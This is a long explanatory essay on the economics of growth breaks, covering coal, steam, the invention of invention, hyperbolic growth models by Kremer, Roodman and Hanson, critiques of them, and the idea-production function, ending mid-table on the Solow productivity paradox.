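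Clark and Jacks's estimate is more convincing for 1800 than for 1860. In 1800 the leading industry was cotton, which spent little on fuel and could use water power. By the 1860s, without coal, Britain would have needed timber from an area larger than England every year, and Clark and Jacks accept that this would have strained Baltic supplies. Demand on that scale would very likely have raised the price of timber. Coal was probably dispensable at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became much less so as the economy grew.

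### What steam engines added

*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) uses growth accounting to measure steam's contribution to growth. The first part of the calculation is the extra steam power per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines and railways. The second is the saving as steam power became cheaper. For example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910, at constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was £38 million a year, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this added 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

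In the working paper behind the article, Crafts gives these contributions to growth in British output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam made almost no measurable difference to growth for the next 60 years. Even at its peak, it accounted for only about a third of the growth in output per worker. In 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. Early engines worked at low pressure and used a great deal of coal. High-pressure engines were far more economical, but textile mills had no suitable boiler for them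 until the 1840s. From Newcomen's engines to those of the early 20th century, the coal needed for a given amount of power fell by more than 90 per cent. (Later technologies also took decades to affect productivity, though less time than steam.)

Crafts's figures leave out any benefits that engine owners did not pay for. These were probably small before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been larger afterwards, when smoother-running engines helped manufacturers concentrate production in cities and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. Including them would strengthen the conclusion that steam mattered most after 1850.

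Bouscasse and colleagues name the steam engine as the main reason land became less important, but the timing is a difficulty. They estimate that land's weight fell sharply after 1760, yet all the steam engines in Britain in 1800 had a combined power of only 35,000 horsepower. Coal already provided nearly four-fifths of the energy used in England and Wales by then, so most of its early effect must have come through heat. Trade also made Britain less dependent on its own land. Cotton grew in America, and after Parliament abolished most duties on imported grain in 1846, much of the grain for Britain's bread came from abroad. Land also mattered less because people spent a smaller part of their income on food as they grew richer.

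### A lasting method of invention

None of this explains why inventions kept coming. Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that earlier bursts of growth faded because people did not understand why their techniques worked. They made iron without understanding metallurgy and practised medicine without knowing about microbes. A craftsman who found a better method by trial and error had little idea how to improve it further, or which other methods were worth trying. Without that knowledge, some of the cleverest people in Europe spent years trying to build perpetual motion machines and turn lead into gold.

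Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, distinguishes knowledge of how to do something from knowledge of why it works. From the 17th century, advances in each began to produce advances in the other. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr gives the example of the vacuum. Evangelista Torricelli showed in 1643 that air has pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a pump to remove air from a vessel, and Denis Papin used the same principle in a model steam engine. Machines also contributed to science. Engineers had been building steam engines for well over a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat, which in Crafts's account finally explained why high pressure was better. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope of 1830 made it possible to see bacteria clearly, which later helped establish the germ theory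 of disease.

Britain had other advantages in turning ideas into products. It had many skilled mechanics who could build a machine from a drawing. Established trades everywhere tried to block inventions that threatened their living, but according to the Nobel committee, the British Parliament gave them fewer chances to succeed.

Mokyr's theory is weakest on the early textile industry. Mokyr acknowledges that the spinning and weaving machines of the Industrial Revolution required almost no science, and that engineers such as George Stephenson and Richard Trevithick had little formal training. Historians can find examples for and against the theory. It fits the 19th century better than the 18th, and better explains why growth continued than why it started.

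There is more direct evidence that the process of invention changed. The economist Walker Hanlon used patents and other records to study who invented things in Britain. In the mid-18th century, most mechanical inventors were manufacturers improving their own trade. From about the 1770s, a new group, who called themselves engineers, made a living from design and invention. They produced more and better inventions than the older kind of inventor, and by the mid-19th century they were the largest group of inventors. In Hanlon's model, a change of this kind can permanently raise an economy's growth rate.

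Crafts reached a similar view from the productivity figures. He wrote in 2021 that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised long-run technological progress, rather than rapid short-run productivity growth. This claim is more important than any estimate for a single machine, but it is harder to test because nobody can measure a method of invention separately from the inventions it produces.

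### The fall in birth rates

Even with steady invention and less dependence on land, population growth could still have absorbed some of the gains, but it eventually slowed. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later, so the population grows quickly for a time and then levels off. Women in England and Wales had nearly five children each on average in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s.

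Falling birth rates cannot have caused Britain's first acceleration in economic growth, because they came later. England's population rose from 6 million to almost 20 million between 1740 and 1860, as growth sped up. French birth rates began to fall around the Revolution of 1789, well before British ones, but France did not industrialize sooner.

The fall in births removed the Malthusian ceiling on income, which Bouscasse and colleagues find was already rising. In England, doubling income raised population growth by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year, so people could stay well above subsistence for centuries before population caught up. If land had kept its earlier weight in production, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually have made wages four times as high as with no productivity growth. With land's 1860 weight, the same productivity growth would have made them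 19 times as high, even if birth rates had never fallen.

Wages would still have stopped rising at that point. Once richer people no longer had more children, that limit disappeared, and continued productivity growth could raise income indefinitely. Smaller families probably also helped by letting parents spend more on each child's education. Mokyr gives more weight to the speed of technological progress, which after 1800 outpaced population growth even while populations were still rising fast, and the order of events supports this view, at least for Britain.

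### Did a technology cause it?

No single technology explains the rise in growth. Coal supplied half of the energy in England and Wales by the first decade of the 18th century, long before growth in income per person picked up. Steam came too late to explain growth before 1830. Cotton machinery came early enough, but other industries were improving too. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey described the period as an age of general improvement rather than an age of cotton or steam.

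Most inventions made existing work more productive. Coal, used first for heat and later to power steam engines, also loosened a limit that would have made every other improvement less valuable as the population grew. Some economists expect AI to loosen the limit set by scarce labour in much the same way. Growth accounting does not capture coal's effect well because it does not estimate what would have happened without coal.

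It is therefore fair to say that technology caused the growth break, if "technology" means a continuing flow of inventions and not one machine. It is still unclear, and may remain so, how much coal contributed and how much the new ways of inventing did, because Britain went through both changes at once and no country had done so before. But coal alone could not have kept growth high. If inventors had run out of ideas in 1830, Britain would still have become richer as existing engines and railways spread, but growth would then have slowed again.

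## What the long record implies about another break

Britain's growth break was the first in income per person, but growth in total output had sped up before. When people took up farming, world population began to grow far faster than it had among hunter-gatherers, and output grew with it. Halperin estimates that world output once took about 100,000 years to double, compared with a few decades today. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to rely on the last 150 years, in which the richest economies grew steadily, or on a much longer record, in which growth sped up.

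The long record measures gross world product, not income per person. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output before then depended mainly on population. Some researchers see one continuous acceleration in these figures, while others see long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. Sceptics think the early figures are too unreliable to show any pattern before the Industrial Revolution.

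### More people, more inventions

Every farmer needs a plough, but one person's idea for a better plough can be used by all of them. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this property of ideas in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In the model, a larger population has more potential inventors, so technology improves faster. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. As Malthus assumed, the population then grows until it has used up the gain, and the larger population improves technology faster still.

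In Kremer's model, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose a population of 10 million takes 1,000 years to double. At 20 million it grows at twice the rate and doubles in 500 years, at 40 million it doubles in 250 years, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than 2,000 years, however many there are. This is called hyperbolic growth, and unlike exponential growth, it reaches infinity on a definite date.

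According to DeLong, Kremer calculated that population growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another after rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. Regions that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This fits the theory, but there were only a few such regions, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

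### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) takes the choice of date as a sign that the three were joking, but the curve fit the data well.

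The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. On a curve like this one, population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. In 1960 there were 3 billion people and almost 67 years left, so the population should have reached 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. It was actually about 5.6, 7 and 7.7 billion in those years, so the forecast was nearly right for three decades and then far too high.

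It failed because people had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

The other half of Kremer's theory, that more people produce more ideas, may still be true. A richer economy can also pay for more laboratories and better education without a larger population. Output could therefore keep accelerating after population no longer does, which is one reason to model gross world product instead of population.

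### Roodman's model of accelerating output

Roodman, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In plain form, the model is:

Growth rate of output = s × output^B + δ + a random shock

Here s reflects how much people invest in future production and how well that investment works. B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. The term δ, which is negative in Roodman's estimates, represents decay, such as worn-out equipment or forgotten techniques. The random shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The exact equation is dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B))dW, where Y is output, dt is a very short time, dW is a random step during that time and σ sets the size of the shocks.

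The growth rate would be constant apart from the shocks if B were zero, and would roughly double whenever output doubled if B were one, as in Kremer's model of population. Roodman puts B at 0.55, using estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Output can reach infinity in a finite time if B is at all above zero.

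Roodman uses an example to show why an economy might behave like this. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles its labour, equipment and skills, which doubles output. It also doubles its technology, which doubles output again, to four. With four times the output to invest, the next generation can add four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from two units to six, and output rises from four to 36. Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that population and technology grow at fixed rates, however much the economy produces.

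Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE, with different random shocks each time. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. When the simulations start from the world economy of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Other versions of the data give medians between 2041 and 2060.

That close fit is limited evidence for the model, because the model was fitted to the whole record. Roodman also tested it more strictly by predicting each observation from earlier data alone. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low in the predicted range. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower.

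Recent growth has fallen well short of the curve. On a curve of this type, the growth rate is roughly 1 divided by (B × the number of years left). With 28 years left in 2019, world output should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. It had doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7 per cent a year. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

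The predicted date has also moved later as data has been added. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the model gave a median of 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved the median to 2047. If world growth stays near its present rate, the date will presumably be later still in future estimates.

The model performs even worse on income per person, which the Industrial Revolution changed most distinctively. Roodman fitted it to income per person for the world and for France, which he chose to represent the frontier because its records go back so far. In both cases the median simulation reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE. The model's success with total output therefore depends heavily on long-run population growth, which is now slowing.

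Roodman does not expect infinite output and takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that something the model leaves out has become important, such as the time it takes to adopt inventions or the limits of natural resources. In one simulation that included a stock of natural resources that production used up, output soared and then collapsed. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another growth explosion. Davidson's report examines whether AI could restore the link between output and invention that falling birth rates weakened.

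### Hanson's hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the same history into phases, each with its own constant growth rate. A new phase could seem to arrive suddenly because it starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. The sector adds only about one percentage point to growth in the first year, but after seven years it is larger than the rest of the economy.

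Hanson fitted this idea to estimates of world output over the last two million years. The results below come from the version revised in 2000, with yearly growth rates calculated from the doubling times.

| Phase | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

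The date for industry looks strange because Hanson's model allows old and new phases to overlap. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly because both competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the shift to industry took much longer. In this model, the world was still halfway through that shift in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years.

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next phase speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double roughly every one to two weeks. Hanson estimated when that phase would begin from how much output grew during earlier phases. Two of the resulting dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper, and others ranged from 2067 to 2120.

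The forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends on a choice between two models that fit almost equally well. Hanson's other version adds the phases together and has an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the version in the table. It needs an extra phase, beginning in 1730, with a doubling time of 58 years, followed by an industrial phase with a doubling time of 15 years. The jumps between these later phases are much smaller. Depending on which jump he extrapolates from, Hanson gets a next doubling time of between about three weeks and four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling in two weeks.

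Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. Hanson's preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise. It also implied that the doubling time should have been falling towards 6.3 years since 2000, but by Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Two transitions would be very little evidence even if the model fitted perfectly. Hanson gets a third example from the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, but admits that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output. The early figures are also uncertain. Hanson places one estimate, of half a million people, at 750,000 BCE. Roodman recalculated it from its stated assumptions and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE.

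The method also assumes that there will be another phase. The past transitions can suggest how much growth might accelerate if one occurs, but not how likely one is. Hanson states the conclusion more cautiously in the abstract of another version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, where the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century.

### Can the early data show any pattern?

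Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data cannot support the theory of continuous acceleration. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeologists' independent estimates, based partly on radiocarbon dates, do not clearly show steady acceleration either. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

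A 50 per cent error in DeLong's population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the pattern of rising growth, and an error that large is entirely possible. His estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the population in the year 1 was actually 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent.

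In the longest reply under Garfinkel's essay, a commenter accepts this point but disputes the conclusion. A model with separate phases needs a growth rate for each phase and a date for each transition, and these extra adjustable numbers should make it fit better than a single curve even if it is wrong. The commenter adds that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve, and that if Garfinkel distrusts guesses about early history, he should also have some suspicion of the familiar idea of distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions.

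These are good arguments against assuming that history came in neat phases. They give much less support to the theory of continuous acceleration, because growth would also have risen after 1500 if the Industrial Revolution was a single long transition. Both explanations fit the reliable data and differ mainly about the period that lacks it.

When Roodman raised or lowered the oldest figures by a factor of up to 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. His forecast therefore does not depend much on how large the ancient economy was. But each check moved all the early figures in the same direction, so these checks do not show whether growth accelerated smoothly.

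Even England's much better records leave room for disagreement. Clark finds an abrupt change around 1800, while Bouscasse and colleagues find a more gradual one beginning in about 1600. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* compares world output with its doubling time and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the long-run trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis "very crude", and it conflicts with Roodman's finding that output in the 19th century was unusually high.

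Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, defends the broader case for explosive growth in *A note on historical economic growth*. He expects that even if better data ruled out smooth acceleration, a good replacement model would still give a substantial chance of explosive growth this century. Hanson's model would, but Garfinkel's alternative has only one transition, which is too few to estimate how often transitions happen or how large they usually are.

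A single transition could still have a cause that later recurs. In a theory that the economists Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, technology, education and family size interacted to end the Malthusian economy. In *The Third Great Transition* (2026), Galor considers a move from human invention to autonomous invention by AI. Such an argument depends on whether AI can take over invention, and a curve fitted to ancient population estimates is almost no help in judging that.

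### How unusual would tenfold growth be?

Some people use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent without fitting any curve to earlier history. British growth per person rose about fifteenfold, so they argue that another tenfold rise should not seem absurd, and that people in the 18th century might have dismissed a forecast of modern growth. Clancy replies that the two accelerations are not comparable, because growth at ten times the average was already common in individual years before the Industrial Revolution.

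Ten times the earlier average growth of 0.07 per cent is only 0.7 per cent, and a slightly better harvest could raise a farming economy's income by more than that. If yearly growth had a standard deviation of four percentage points (an illustrative figure, not Clancy's), it would be 0.7 per cent or more in about 44 per cent of years. In a modern economy where growth averages 2 per cent with a standard deviation of two points, ten times that average would be 20 per cent, which is nine standard deviations above it. Even in the Second World War, when the United States put idle workers and factories to use, its GDP grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year, and only for three years.

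Clancy therefore measures the original acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth, which gives the figure of about 2.8 per cent a year for frontier economies today. This is a strong argument against treating the fifteenfold rise as evidence for 20 per cent growth, because when the starting rate is close to zero, even a large multiple can be a change that people would hardly notice from one year to the next.

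But yearly variation is a poor measure of how unusual a lasting change is. Harvests mostly affect income for a year or two. If a good harvest raises income by 5 per cent and the next harvest is normal, growth is 5 per cent in the first year and about minus 4.8 per cent in the second, which adds almost nothing to average growth over 60 years. Medieval England had many years of rapid growth, but it never had six decades in which growth averaged 1 per cent while the population also grew quickly.

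The method also makes the size of a future break depend on things that have little to do with technology. If governments became better at preventing recessions and halved the yearly variation in growth, an equally unusual acceleration on Clancy's scale would be half as large, even though inventors could do as much as before.

Comparing averages over longer periods avoids some of these problems. In Broadberry and colleagues' figures, British income per person grew by 0.19 to 0.56 per cent a year across four periods between 1700 and 1830, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. Growth then rose to 1.22 per cent a year between 1830 and 1870, five to six standard deviations above the earlier average. Gordon's growth rates for three periods in America since 1870 are 1.8, 2.4 and 1.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points. A rise of the same number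 of standard deviations from 2 per cent would bring American growth to roughly 4 per cent a year.

This is a rough calculation from seven periods of unequal length. Most of the British periods are shorter than the American ones, which probably exaggerates how much British growth normally varied and makes the answer too low. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on the scale used. The same historical break corresponds to growth of 2.8 per cent on one scale and 4 per cent or somewhat more on another, both far below 20 per cent.

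Neither figure is an upper limit. A standard deviation describes how surprising a change would be to someone who knew only the earlier growth rates, and a new technology could change the process that produced them. Under Clancy's argument, the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for tenfold growth, so people who predict such growth need evidence about the technology itself.

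## Why growth in the richest economies has stayed near two per cent

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The resulting forecast missed by only about 5 per cent. It was slightly too high, even though antibiotics, television, jet aircraft and computers all arrived after 1929.

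Newer figures fit a constant growth rate less closely. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put growth at 1.76 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 per cent from 1929 to 2007, partly because statisticians now measure prices better and count some spending on ideas as output. At those rates, income in 2007 was roughly 40 per cent above the pre-1929 trend. But a rise of about half a percentage point is small given how much more research the world was doing by then.

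### Why more researchers should have meant faster growth

Kremer's model of population rests on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Paul Romer had already built this property into a theory of modern growth in 1990. In Romer's model, and in several that followed, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its researchers would grow twice as fast for as long as it kept them.

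Jones compared this prediction with the historical record. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so the prediction implied that growth should have risen about fivefold. Instead, total factor productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan, even though Japan more than tripled its number of researchers in 22 years. Counting only a country's own researchers may be misleading, since ideas cross borders, but the number of researchers was rising steeply in all four countries.

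Growth varies so much from year to year that Jones's tests could not rule out a rise of nearly two percentage points between the years before 1929 and those after 1950. But they would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise in American growth, to around 10 per cent a year.

### The idea-production function

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept most of Romer's model but changed the equation for new ideas, so that long-run growth no longer depended on the number of researchers. An equation of this kind, linking research effort and existing knowledge to the growth of technology, is called an idea-production function. The version in Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, is roughly:

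Growth rate of technology = constant × research effort × technology^(−β)

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the equation is the same as Romer's. If β is 1, a given team of researchers produces half as much percentage growth once technology has doubled. If β is 3, it produces only an eighth as much. (The full equation also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, which is left out here.)

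In a steady state, technology grows at a constant rate, so the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too. As technology advances, the last term shrinks by β times technology's growth rate each year. Research effort has to grow at the same rate to make up for it. Therefore:

Growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort ÷ β

With β at 3, technology grows by 1 per cent a year if research effort grows by 3 per cent a year, and by 2 per cent if research effort grows by 6 per cent.

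This result depends on the growth rate of the number of researchers, not on the number itself. To see the effect of a larger number, suppose the economy in the first example suddenly doubles its research effort, which then keeps growing by 3 per cent a year as before.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | the same |
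| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% higher |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% higher |

Growth doubles at first, but the faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back. The result is a level effect, and how quickly growth falls depends on β. By Jones's formula, growth falls halfway back to its old rate in 14 years if β is 3, but in about 200 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, the distinction between level and growth effects would hardly matter to anyone alive today.

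In this model, electricity, antibiotics and jet aircraft did not lift growth above its trend because the trend is made up of inventions like these, and without new ones growth would have fallen. An invention would raise the growth rate permanently only if it made research effort grow faster or slowed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Better lighting and faster travel have little effect on either, but a machine that could do research might have a large one.

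### How much harder ideas have become

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculate research productivity by dividing growth by research effort. They mostly measure effort as R&D spending divided by the pay of graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year. Estimates of the increase in effort for the whole industry range from eightfold to 26-fold, depending on which firms' research is included.

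Bloom and colleagues find that research effort across the American economy rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant.

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth of technology gives an estimate of β. For chips it is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2, and for the whole economy it is a little over 3. A given improvement in chips has therefore made further ideas harder to find by an unusually small amount, and research productivity fell so far only because chips improved so much.

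Economists who wanted to keep something like Romer's model explained the economy-wide figures by suggesting that the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Each product may then still have the same number of people improving it, and their productivity need not have fallen. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single crops, diseases and firms. Research productivity fell by 6 to 10 per cent a year for corn and by about 9 per cent a year on average across their samples of firms. However, it rose for cotton on one measure, and for cancer it rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

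Whether progress is getting harder depends partly on the definition of "harder". According to an OECD chapter, American corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research. Each extra bushel took about as much research as before, but annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent because yields were higher by the end. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are what matter for the long-run growth rate. Besides, steady absolute gains from constant research would mean a β of 1, so an estimate of 3 implies that even absolute gains have become harder.

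Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had increased. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the study, puts the increase at 50 per cent since 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure of any rise. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording resembles later patents but not earlier ones, tripled per dollar of research. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patenting declined. Asterisk's explanation is that productive firms no longer win business from unproductive ones as readily as they used to.

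Patents may be a poor measure of progress, however. If each one still raised productivity by the same percentage and firms still used them as well as before, growth should have sped up. The average patent's stock market value has also fallen, which could mean either weaker inventions or worse markets for them. If markets are the problem, Bloom and colleagues have overestimated β for recent decades, and better competition policy could bring a substantial one-time gain. But the study begins in the 1970s, and by then research effort had been growing faster than productivity for decades.

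### Sources of growth that cannot last

If growth depends on how fast research effort grows, the next question is what made that effort grow. Fernald and Jones split the growth of about 2 per cent a year in American output per hour between 1950 and 2007 as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Education and other skills | 0.4 | 20% |
| Larger share of workers doing research | 1.2 | 58% |
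| Growth in the number of people | 0.4 | 21% |

Research effort in the advanced countries grew by 4.2 per cent a year over this period. Only about one point of that came from a growing workforce, and the rest came from moving a larger share of workers into research. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot rise for ever. Years of schooling also cannot keep growing faster than the human lifespan. Americans born in the 1880s had about seven years of education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but the increase has since stopped. Without further gains from these two sources, only the 0.4 points a year from population growth remain. Jones's later estimate also attributes 0.3 points a year to the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans at work, and leaves only 0.3 from population growth.

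This accounting assumes the idea-production function, so it cannot also be evidence for it. It also implies an awkward coincidence, because if most growth came from temporary sources, those sources must have happened to add up to about 2 per cent for decade after decade. That is possible, but the model does not explain it. In 1995 Jones raised a similar objection to rival models, arguing that only an astonishing accident could have made several lasting changes cancel out and leave growth constant.

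The number of researchers is also far from its limit. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two people in every thousand. If development in China, India and elsewhere eventually multiplied that number by three to seven, income would rise by 44 to 91 per cent. Even half of that gain, spread over a century, would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Many talented people in rich countries never become inventors. In 2016, for example, women made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors.

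Growth in research employment has already slowed in the OECD countries, from 4.1 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. It hardly slowed if China and Russia are included, but some Chinese research was catching up with existing technology rather than advancing it.

### Gordon's great inventions and Mokyr's reply

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon attributes the American growth record to the kinds of inventions behind it. He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique. It brought running water, household appliances, antibiotics and air conditioning, and many such changes could happen only once. He thinks later inventions, including computers, have changed a narrower part of life. He also expects inequality, debt, an ageing population and stalled education to slow income growth.

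This account fits the productivity figures better than a constant β does. Growth in output per hour dropped after 1970, while research effort was still growing quickly. Fernald and Jones accept that their equation may be too smooth. New ideas might come in waves that follow general-purpose technologies, or get easier to find after some point, or run out.

Gordon's argument is weaker as a forecast. Running water could only be introduced once, but that is little evidence against future inventions of equal value. An observer in 1870 could not have named most of the great inventions that followed, and nobody today can list the ones people might still make.

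Mokyr replies that there is no technological reason for progress to slow. He argues that GDP, which statisticians designed for a "wheat-and-steel economy", misses a growing share of the benefits from better services and new products. He also argues that better instruments still help science and technology advance each other, as the microscope did in the 19th century. X-ray crystallography, which works out a molecule's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, revealed the structure of DNA and contributed to 29 other Nobel Prize-winning projects.

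The measurement argument is hard to settle, because official figures also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics and clean water during Gordon's great century. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it has worsened by enough to account for it. The argument about tools is more persuasive as a reason why invention need not stop. But researchers' instruments improved enormously between 1971 and 2014, and Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell even with that help.

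### What each account predicts if nothing new intervenes

Gordon expects the typical American's disposable income to barely grow. Mokyr expects innovation to continue at least as fast as before, with benefits that GDP does not fully measure, but he gives no growth rate to check against later data. Jones's model gives the most definite prediction. Once education and the share of people working in research stop rising, growth depends on how fast the population grows. If β is 3 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person would eventually grow by only about 0.3 per cent a year.

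Population may not grow at all. Women in rich countries had fewer than two children each on average in the late 2010s, which is too few to keep the population stable without immigration. The table applies Jones's equation to different futures for research effort, with β set to 3 and technology initially growing by 1 per cent a year.

| Research effort | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Growth per year by then | In the long run |
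|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 2.7 | 1% | Growth stays at 1% |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.8 | 0.4% | Growth falls to 0.3% |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 0.25% | Growth approaches zero, but technology keeps improving |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.4 | 0.1% | Technology never passes 1.6 |

In the last row, progress has a ceiling because a population that shrinks at a steady rate does only a finite amount of research, however long it survives. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario. If ideas never got harder to find, the ceiling would be higher but would still exist.

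None of these futures is close. The share of people in research could keep rising for generations, so growth might stay near its present rate long after the population has started to fall. Fernald and Jones say they do not know when the slowdown would come. American income per person has grown more slowly since 2000, as it might early in such a slowdown, but growth has recovered after worse decades.

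## Why computers and the Internet did not change the growth rate

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had pioneered growth accounting thirty years earlier, wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms were spending heavily on computers, yet output per hour was growing much more slowly than before 1973. Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, notes that in the sentence before the quoted one, Solow had described the slowdown as happening everywhere, not only in the United States.

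Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s and then slowed again. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, gives these averages for American output per hour. The doubling times are calculated from these averages.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 years |
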